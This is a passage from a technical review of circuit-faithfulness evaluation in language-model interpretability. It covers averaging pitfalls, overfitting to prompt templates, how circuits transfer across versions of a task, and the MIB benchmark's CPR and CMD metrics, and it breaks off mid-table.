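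They also give a practical reason to compare the circuit with the model. A text usually supplies only one next word for each context, although many others might have been possible. The model gives a probability for every token, which is much more information per prompt. If the model's probabilities were close to the true ones, comparing the circuit with the model would also be an efficient way to estimate how well the circuit matches the true distribution.

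Li and Janson acknowledge that this assumption may be unreasonable. Larger models achieve a loss more than 1 lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's probabilities must be at least that far from the true ones. Using a larger model's probabilities as the standard would help, but there is no larger model to use when the one under study is the largest available. However, the assumption matters only if the goal is to measure accuracy. GPT-2's own output, even where it is wrong, is the right standard for describing what GPT-2 does.

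The correct answers are still a sensible standard for some questions. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes individual predictions but not the average loss. A circuit without the noise fully explains how the model performs the task, but it does not reproduce the model's output. Leaving out the noise is reasonable when studying how the model gets the right answer, but the noise is part of the explanation of why it gives a particular output.

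### Averaging over prompts

All these measures produce a number for each prompt, which researchers combine into one score. There are two ways to calculate the percentage of the logit difference that a circuit recovers:

ratio of averages = average circuit logit difference / average model logit difference

average of ratios = average of (circuit logit difference / model logit difference)

Two invented prompts show how far apart these can be.

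| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 91% or 140% |

The ratio of averages is 2.5 / 2.75, or 91%, while the average of the two ratios, 80% and 200%, is 140%. The circuit appears to fall slightly short of the model on the first measure and to go well beyond it on the second. The ratio of averages weights each prompt in proportion to the model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts ten times as much as prompt 2. The average of ratios weights the two prompts equally.

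Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the individual percentages instead, the IOI circuit's scores were substantially higher. This implies that the circuit tends to recover a larger share of the logit difference on prompts where the model's own logit difference is small. The scores were also higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it came second.

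Normalising with a baseline, as in the formula for f, can give a high score to a circuit that has no preference between the answers. Hanna and colleagues include a task in which GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". The model's average logit difference in favour of the stereotyped pronoun is 0.88 on these prompts and −3.22 on the counterfactual prompts. A circuit with no preference has a logit difference of 0, so it scores 3.22 / 4.10, or 0.79. To reach 0.85, a circuit needs a logit difference of only 0.27, less than a third of the model's. On IOI, where the baseline is 0.03, a circuit with no preference scores about 0.

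### Errors that cancel

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores on IOI vary widely between prompts, with several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by very small numbers can produce such values. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. A few prompts like this can dominate an average of per-prompt ratios, but they have almost no effect on a ratio of averages.

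However, a few strange prompts do not account for all of the spread. The interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points. Results for the Docstring circuit also varied a lot from prompt to prompt when Miller and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. A probability cannot exceed 1, so small denominators cannot explain that result.

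An average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 7 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit has 4 on both. Both average 4, so the ratio of averages is 100%, but the circuit is wrong on both prompts and has missed whatever makes the model more confident on one than the other. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, they warn, the circuit is at least partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones.

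KL divergence prevents this cancellation if researchers calculate it for each prompt before averaging. No prompt can have a negative divergence, so an error on one cannot offset an error on another. In the example, with only two possible names, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.51 nats, and the average is 0.26. Averaging the absolute error in the logit difference would also work, giving 3 instead of 0. With either measure, a low average can still hide a few prompts on which the circuit fails badly, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

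## Circuits fitted to prompt templates

A faithfulness score also depends on the prompts. Most circuit studies generate them from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places or numbers. A circuit can therefore score well on every prompt a template produces and still fail when the same task is worded differently.

### What a template fixes in advance

Templates make ablation experiments practical. An original prompt and its counterfactual usually need the same number of tokens, and computing the logit difference requires a known right answer and a wrong one. With a template, the experimenter controls the length and the answer, makes a counterfactual by changing a slot, and can generate thousands of prompts from a short list of words.

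Wang and colleagues' 15 IOI templates each come in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the name that should complete the sentence and B is the other name. Counting the answer, "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" is ABBA and "John and Mary … John gave a drink to" is BABA. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, still uses this design, filling 15 families of templates in both orders.

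Each of these sentences opens with a clause that names two people, and exactly one of the names is repeated later. A search on such prompts cannot show what the model does when both names are repeated or when there are three people.

Even so, Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scores consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small's own accuracy is 98.8% on ABBA and 99.6% on BABA, so the gap is not due to one order being much harder for the model. The published 87% covers both orders together, so it probably overstates how well the circuit matches the model on ABBA prompts.

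### Fitting prompts, templates and mixtures

A circuit can fit its prompts in different ways, and a test that catches one problem can miss the others.

| Problem | How it can arise | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit fits the sampled prompts | The search keeps edges that help with the names it happened to see | Score the circuit on new prompts from the same templates, and repeat the search on a new sample |
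| The circuit fits the template | The search drops edges that matter only when the sentence has another form | Score the circuit on rewordings that the full model still handles |
| The circuit averages over mechanisms | The model handles some prompts by one route and the rest by another, and the search keeps parts of both | Search on each group of prompts separately, then score each circuit on the other groups |

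Testing a circuit on new prompts from the same templates shows only whether it overfits the sampled prompts. The private test set in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which uses unseen names, is a test of this kind. The new prompts have the same frames and the same mixture of mechanisms as the search prompts, so a circuit fitted to either can still score well.

### New samples from the same template

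*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its searches on many samples while keeping the prompt template fixed. In its main task, which is copying, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated five words with others. The study used five conditions, drawing words from each of four frequency bands in the training text and from a mixture of all four. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it ran ACDC three times per condition with newly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits.

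In every model except the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on held-out prompts from its own band. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random edge sets, but this is weaker evidence because the random sets, though they had as many edges as the circuit, did not necessarily form a path from input to output.

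The choice of edges was much less stable. The overlap between two searches on the same band, measured as shared edges divided by edges in either circuit, averaged 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Comparing circuits from different bands lowered the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from drawing a new sample, not from how common the words were. Held-out scores alone would not have shown this variation in edges, because circuits with quite different edges all scored well.

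*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats such circuits as the same mechanism if they work on each other's inputs, if no band specifically needs the edges found only in its own circuits, and if activations from one band can stand in for those from another. To test whether a band needs its own edges, the study started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy:

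transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means that the edges help equally everywhere. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Exchanging activations between bands also suggested a single mechanism.

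The same tests can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. The study trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two cues, and the tests then found circuits that differed in function as well as in edges.

The copying result covers changes in word frequency but not changes in wording. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the study could not have found a mechanism that differs only in which positions it reads from. Those positions may be what changes when a sentence takes a new form.

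### The worst prompts within a template

The spread of scores across individual prompts suggested that a good average can hide failures. To find the worst failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits on a million prompt pairs per task. They paired each of 1,000 original prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts, so a replacement activation for IOI could come from a sentence with a different place and object. They then repeated the test with matched pairs, which for IOI differ only in the names. The table gives the circuits' KL divergence from the full model.

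| Circuit | Any pair: average | 99th percentile | Worst | Matched pair: average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Mixing the pairs tests Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI, which gives the place and the object no role. If the explanation were complete, replacing them should do little harm, but the average divergence was almost nine times as high with mixed pairs as with matched ones. In the worst case, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Some of this damage may be spoofing, since the circuit receives signals about a sentence that conflicts with the one it is completing. On Docstring, for example,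 seven of the ten worst cases used the same counterfactual, which often led the circuit to answer "file", a word that was in the counterfactual but not in the original.

The failures on matched pairs are harder to attribute to the test. In each of the ten worst IOI pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model outputs the right name, but the circuit repeats the giver's name. All ten sentences use the same template ("Then, … and … had a lot of fun at the …"), so the circuit can fail badly even when the template doesn't change. In four of the ten, however, the counterfactual happens to contain one of the original names, which may have caused the circuit's errors.

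Because "kiss" and "necklace" often appear in the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. These two objects do give especially high divergences across the whole sample. But "basketball" appears in four of the ten worst mixed pairs, as often as "kiss", so romance is at most part of the explanation. The dataset has only eight objects, which makes it hard to tell what the ones with high divergences have in common.

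The Greater-Than circuit performed much better. On the ten worst matched pairs, all its most likely endings were valid. For "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", though, the model's top predictions were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. The circuit reproduces the rule that the second year must be later, but not the model's tendency to predict round numbers.

The paper also calculates how many random pairs a researcher needs to put an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence, such as the 99th. For the 99th percentile, the researcher sorts the sampled divergences and uses the one 99.5% of the way up as the bound. This value is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sample falls below the true 99th percentile, where 99% would be expected. According to the binomial distribution, 1,049 independent pairs are enough to keep the probability of this below 5%.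 The bound holds only for sentences from the same templates and word lists, and it doesn't limit how large the divergence can be in the worst 1% of cases.

### Sentences with both names repeated

In the usual account, the IOI circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences where this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. In a longer version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so the right answer occurs more often than the wrong one. The table gives the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each type, with the share of the full model's figure in brackets.

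| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The extra mentions of "Mary" make the task harder for the model but hardly affect the circuit. The circuit does the task better than the model on these prompts, so it fails to describe the model's behavior.

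The cause is how the test treats token positions. In the standard templates, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's description includes a path to the Duplicate Token Heads from the position of the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, they removed the signal that "Mary" was also repeated. The S-Inhibition Heads received only the signal about "John", so the circuit ruled out "John" as the answer. One of these heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

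Nainani and colleagues then repeated Wang and colleagues' search procedure on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with the same kinds of role. The circuit needed 10 edges beyond the original 110 when "Mary" appeared twice, and 20 when it appeared three times. The new edges lower the logit difference because they make the S-Inhibition Heads suppress "Mary" as well. With three mentions, this brings the circuit much closer to the model. With two, the improvement is slight, from 29% above the model to 23% below it.

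Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. This holds for its heads but not for the published list of edges. The edges missing from that list start at a second "Mary", which the standard templates don't contain, so no search on those templates could have found them.

### Circuits moved between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, using automated search. They wrote 32 prompt versions across four tasks. The IOI versions include both name orders, a passive sentence, a sentence with three people, a sentence with letters instead of names, and a prompt with a filler sentence that repeats the right answer, as in Nainani and colleagues' prompts. Entity-binding prompts give a list such as "the key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and the model must predict the contents of one box. The other two tasks are addition and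 completing a repeated sequence of names.

For each version, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts. They measured transfer from version i to version j as

shortfall = f(circuit found on j, tested on j) − f(circuit found on i, tested on j)

The study compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. It counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

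| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs did. One of those pairs consists of the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, so the circuit found on at least one order did not transfer to the other.

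Some of GPT-2 small's failures may occur because the model itself struggles. It answers 61% of the prompts with three people correctly and 68% of those with a filler sentence. Llama-3.1-8B gets 100% on every IOI version, yet only one of its seven pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first box in a list of eight scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box. The model was 96% to 99% accurate at the first, fourth and seventh positions, so its accuracy varied much less across these positions than the circuit's score did between the first and eighth.

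The edge overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also showed that a search can merge mechanisms without lowering the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition does not work on entity binding, nor does one found on entity binding work on addition. They then searched on a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both tasks.

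| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has the same number of edges as each single-task circuit and scores at least as well on that circuit's task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could mistake it for one mechanism that performs both tasks. The same mistake could happen within a single task if the model handles some of the task's prompts differently from others.

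Rai and colleagues look for such groups without labelling the prompts. They compute EAP-IG's edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and search for a circuit in each cluster. They tested this on the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different versions in four of the seven cases and showed a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random groups produced such a separation in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method finds only the clearest differences.

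If prompts differ in mechanism, a researcher could look for one circuit per prompt. Wu and Barez (2026) tried this in *Query Circuits* and found that single-prompt circuits can be less faithful than a circuit found on the whole dataset. On IOI, with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, EAP-IG circuits found on single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its overall performance. These figures are not fully comparable because errors on different prompts can cancel in the dataset's average. Wu and Barez attribute the difference partly to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces. Averaging can therefore improve a circuit, though it can also hide differences between prompts. The same noise may weaken clustering methods that rely on edge scores from single prompts.

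Single prompts also make the usual score unstable. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, the model scores −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the counterfactual, and the circuit scores 0.10. The gap between the two prompts is only 0.12, so the normalised score is above 2. They use a different formula:

score = 1 − min( |m(full model) − m(circuit)| / |m(full model) − m(counterfactual)|, 1 )

This gives 1 for an exact match and never falls below 0. In the example, the circuit misses the model's value by 0.14, which is more than the gap, so it scores 0.

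Wu and Barez find better circuits for a prompt by also searching on paraphrases of it. They compute edge scores for the original prompt and up to nine others, build a circuit from each, test them all on the original prompt and keep the best. GPT-4o writes the paraphrases for exam questions, but for IOI they are nine other IOI prompts. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the best circuits reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 of Llama-3.2-1B's edges, while searching on the original prompt alone took about 200,000.

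Keeping the best of ten circuits raises the score even if the circuits differ partly by chance. Wu and Barez test for this on one IOI prompt and find 66 edges in all of its 500-edge circuits and in the circuit for the whole dataset. Another 23 edges are missing only from the circuit found on the original prompt. The circuits therefore share a core of edges, but a search on one prompt can miss edges that all the others find.

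A second experiment tests how useful the circuits are for reducing gender bias. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small shows strong gender bias, Wu and Barez removed the gender-related features they had identified in either the best or the worst of ten circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuit and 0.23 with the worst. The reduction per feature removed was also about five times as large with the best circuit. These results support using the score to choose between circuits for one prompt, although the chosen circuit may still fail when the same question is reworded.

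### Overfitted circuits or different components

Poor transfer can mean that the search fitted the circuit to one wording and missed edges the model uses more widely, or that the model uses different components for different wordings. The first step in deciding between these explanations is to check the full model's performance on the new version. If the model fails there, a low score is little evidence about the circuit. If the model succeeds, as Llama-3.1-8B does on every version of IOI, the circuit lacks something the model uses there, but either explanation could still be right.

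Running circuit discovery again on the other wording gives more information, especially if researchers also check what the shared components do. For sentences that repeat both names, Nainani and colleagues found the same attention heads in the same roles, with extra connections from the new positions. This supports the explanation that the original circuit was too narrow, rather than that the model switched to another mechanism.

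The evidence for different components is stronger in entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between circuits falls from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring list positions to 0.41 for the first and last, and transfer weakens as overlap falls. Rai and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms for this task, where earlier work had described one circuit.

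A component can also keep its general role while its inputs change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Franco et al., 2026) traced IOI circuits for individual prompts and found that they group into families by template. Name Mover Heads still copied the name, but they could carry different internal signals in different templates, a difference that comparing lists of heads would miss.

Transfer in only one direction is particularly hard to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on rarer words in the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges and included most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number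 of edges, so size cannot explain their 86 one-way results. In those cases, one version's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

Their noise allowance accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of search prompts, and the copying experiments show that a new search sample can change over 40% of a circuit's edges. Those circuits still worked on each other's inputs, so the effect on transfer may be small. Searching twice on separate samples of the same version would measure this effect, because it would show how large the shortfall is when the wording stays the same.

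A more direct test would be to remove edges from the full model. Suppose a search on passive sentences finds edges that a search on active sentences did not. If removing them harms the model's performance only on passive sentences, the model uses different components for the two forms. If performance drops on both forms, the search on active sentences missed edges that the model needed. If performance drops on neither, the edges may be unnecessary, or backup components may have replaced their function.

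## Benchmarks and leaderboards that rank discovery methods

Researchers who propose a new search algorithm have to show that it works better than existing ones. They can compare the circuits it finds with a reference circuit or measure how faithful those circuits are. Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, but it means researchers judge both circuits and the methods that find them by the same score.

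### Agreement with hand-found circuits

In their 2023 paper, Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC and other methods against circuits that people had found by hand, including the ones for IOI and Greater-Than. They ran each method at many settings, from ones that keep very few edges to ones that keep nearly all, and calculated two rates for each result:

true positive rate = reference edges kept / all reference edges

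false positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges

An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it is 1 if the method ranks every reference edge above every non-reference edge, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random. No method had the largest area in every case, and the ranking of methods depended on the task, the output measure and the replacement values.

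An ROC curve can look excellent even when most of the edges a method finds are wrong, because a circuit contains so few of the model's edges. Suppose a reference circuit contains 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A method that finds 80% of the reference edges and wrongly includes 2% of the others returns 400 right edges and about 640 wrong ones.

A hand-found circuit also depends on the experiments behind it. A search for the IOI circuit that uses Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts and logit difference partly repeats their experiment, so we should expect some agreement with their circuit. A search that uses a different replacement may disagree with it and still describe the model well, as happened with the position edge in X-Proportion. If a method finds an edge that the human analysts missed, the comparison also counts that edge as a mistake, so a method that found the true circuit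 could score lower than one that reproduced the analysts' errors.

### Models trained to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this dependence on human analysis with a set of small transformers trained to contain a circuit that the researchers chose in advance. The researchers write down an algorithm as a set of variables, such as "which name is repeated", and assign each variable to a component of the network. Training then combines three goals:

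1. The network should give the right answers on ordinary inputs.
2. If a component's activation comes from a different input, the output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when the matching variable comes from that input.
3. Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit should leave the output unchanged.

These networks learn their weights by gradient descent, so they resemble ordinary models more than the compiled Tracr models do. Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to train a model for their benchmark, MIB. The model has six layers with four heads each and implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because the circuit is known, researchers can also grade for completeness, which they cannot measure automatically in an ordinary model.

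These models are imperfect stand-ins for ordinary ones. Mueller and colleagues point out that InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. The third training goal also discourages the network from spreading the task over components outside the circuit. Ordinary training has no such goal, and GPT-2 small has backup heads and heads that lower the right answer's score, so a method could do well on InterpBench and still handle redundancy and cancellation badly. The training also defines the circuit by the effects of swapping activations between inputs, so the circuit is known only with respect to that kind of replacement.

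### Tasks, models and test sets in MIB

MIB grades methods mainly by faithfulness. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate a particular variable inside a model. The circuit track covers four tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Change in the counterfactual prompt | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names the person who receives something | A third name replaces the giver's second mention | All four |
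| Arithmetic | Adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits | Different numbers | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple choice | Picks the colour of an object, which the prompt states | Order or labels of the options | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC | Answers school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | Order or labels of the options | Gemma-2 2B (Easy), Llama-3.1 8B (both) |

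The fourth model, GPT-2 small, appears only on IOI. It gets 6% of the colour questions right, so a circuit would have little behaviour to explain. The other three models date from 2024.

Every original prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so all methods use the same replacements. Users search for circuits on a training set, adjust their methods on a validation set, and can test as often as they like on a public test set. To get a score on the private test set, they upload their circuits to a website that evaluates them without revealing the prompts.

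For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places among the four sets without overlap. The private prompts therefore have new sentence frames as well as new names, which makes them a stronger test than prompts with only new names. But every frame names two people and then repeats one of them, so the private set does not cover the larger changes in wording that Rai and colleagues tested.

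### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods without choosing a single circuit size. They therefore ask each method for circuits of many sizes and plot the normalised faithfulness score f against k, the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. Two areas on this plot summarise the method:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD (circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

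Here Cₖ is the circuit of size k. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and joins the points with straight lines.

Two hypothetical methods show how the measures differ. Method A's circuits overshoot the full model at middle sizes, while method B's match it when they include at least 20% of the edges.

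| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method A | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| f, method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For method A, the CPR is the sum of three areas:

0.2 × (0 + 1)/2 + 0.3 × (1 + 1.6)/2 + 0.5 × (1.6 + 1)/2 = 0.10 + 0.39 + 0.65 = 1.14

The CMD uses the distances from 1, which are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0:

0.2 × (1 + 0)/2 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.6)/2 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.34

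The area below A's curve and above 1 is 0.24. CPR counts this area as a gain and CMD counts it as an error, so A wins on CPR and B wins on CMD.

Mueller and colleagues also build circuits differently for the two measures. When a method gives each edge a score, they keep the highest-scoring edges for CPR and the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD. CPR circuits therefore leave out edges that the method scores as harmful to the right answer, while CMD circuits include them.

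Both measures depend mostly on large circuits, because an area gives equal weight to equal ranges of k. Circuits that keep more than 50% of the edges get half of the weight, and those that keep 2% or less get only 2%. If faithfulness stayed at 0 until circuits kept 50% of the edges, then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model, the CPR would be 0.25 and the CMD 0.75, which is close to how random circuits score.

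Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, a range that barely affects either measure. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards would have a CMD of only 0.035. The best methods on GPT-2 small's IOI task score 0.02 or 0.03. Such scores show that a method does well at larger sizes, but not that it finds good circuits at the small sizes people might study.

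### Results by method

The table gives some results on the public test set, with counterfactual activations as the replacement. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve on the trained model with the known circuit. One version of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input embeddings, as described earlier, and the other blends their activations one layer at a time.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
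|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching on each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

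All the CMD and CPR figures in the table are for IOI. Across the whole benchmark, Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs does best on average, and that EAP-IG on activations, plain EAP and UGS are also competitive. Methods that select nodes instead of edges generally do worse, because including one node counts as including all the edges that leave it.

Activation patching does best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may do poorly on Qwen-2.5 because it is so slow that they used fewer prompts, or because it ignores interactions between edges. A comparison on GPT-2 small alone would have made it look like the best method.

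The UGS results show how much CPR depends on overshooting. UGS trains its circuits to match the full model, and they match it closely, with a CMD of 0.03. Their curve hardly rises above 1, so their CPR cannot be much higher than 1. EAP-IG on inputs has the same CMD on GPT-2 small but a CPR of 1.85, because dropping harmful edges raises the logit difference well above the full model's. On IOI with Gemma-2, its CPR is 3.20, so its circuits' normalised score is on average more than three times the full model's.

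Ranking methods by how well they recover the known circuit gives a different order. Information flow routes, which keeps an edge when the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, has the worst faithfulness on GPT-2 small of the non-random methods in the table, but it identifies the known circuit as well as EAP-IG on inputs does. Activation patching ranks the known circuit's edges worse than chance. The faithfulness and recovery scores come from different models, so they do not show that faithful circuits are wrong. Testing that would require both scores on the same model.

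CMD scores on the private test set were mostly close to the public ones, so the methods had not simply fitted the public names. CPR was less stable. On ARC Challenge, the CPR score of EAP-IG on inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to random, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. Unlike CMD, CPR depends on whether an edge's score is positive or negative, so it may have fallen because edges that helped on the public questions did not help on the private ones.

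### The objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues tested GIM, their version of EAP with a corrected backward pass, on the public test set. Its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs, but its CMD was comparable to EAP-IG's. They suggest that GIM may be particularly good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which CMD does not measure because it ranks edges by absolute score.

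They also argue that CMD gives worse scores to methods that correctly detect harmful components. Suppose four components of equal size add 2, 2, 2 and −3 to the logit difference, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the full model. One method estimates all four effects correctly, while another makes a single error, estimating the −3 as −1. To compute CMD, the benchmark adds components to the circuit in order of absolute score.

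| Components kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, correct estimates | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.13 |
| f, −3 mistaken for −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |

The correct method ranks the harmful component first, and its CMD is about twice as high as the mistaken method's. CPR does not reward the better estimate either. Both methods rank the harmful component last when they use signed scores, so both get a CPR of 1.13.

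The objection holds for this way of building circuits, but not for every use of CMD. A circuit that contains only the −3 component is a poor description of a model that gives the right answer, even though the component is real. A method could leave that component out of the smallest circuits and add it once there are enough helpful components to balance it. MIB allows this because users can upload a separate circuit for each size instead of a single list of scores.

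CPR is not a good replacement when the goal is to describe the model, because it rewards a method for recognising the Negative Name Movers and then leaving them out. GIM's high CPR is evidence that GIM estimates the direction of effects well, but not that its circuits reproduce the model better than EAP-IG's.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models invited researchers to compete on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods:

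- Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry, a hybrid, averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a trained mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores.
- Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they turn into a circuit. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and removed edges that switched between helping and harming. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for helpful edges, and used an optimisation method to choose the whole set of edges instead of selecting them greedily.
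- Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table gives their CPR on the private test set. It includes EAP-IG's scores on both test sets because the baseline scores that Arad and colleagues label as private match the public scores Mueller and colleagues had published.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
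|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs), public | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
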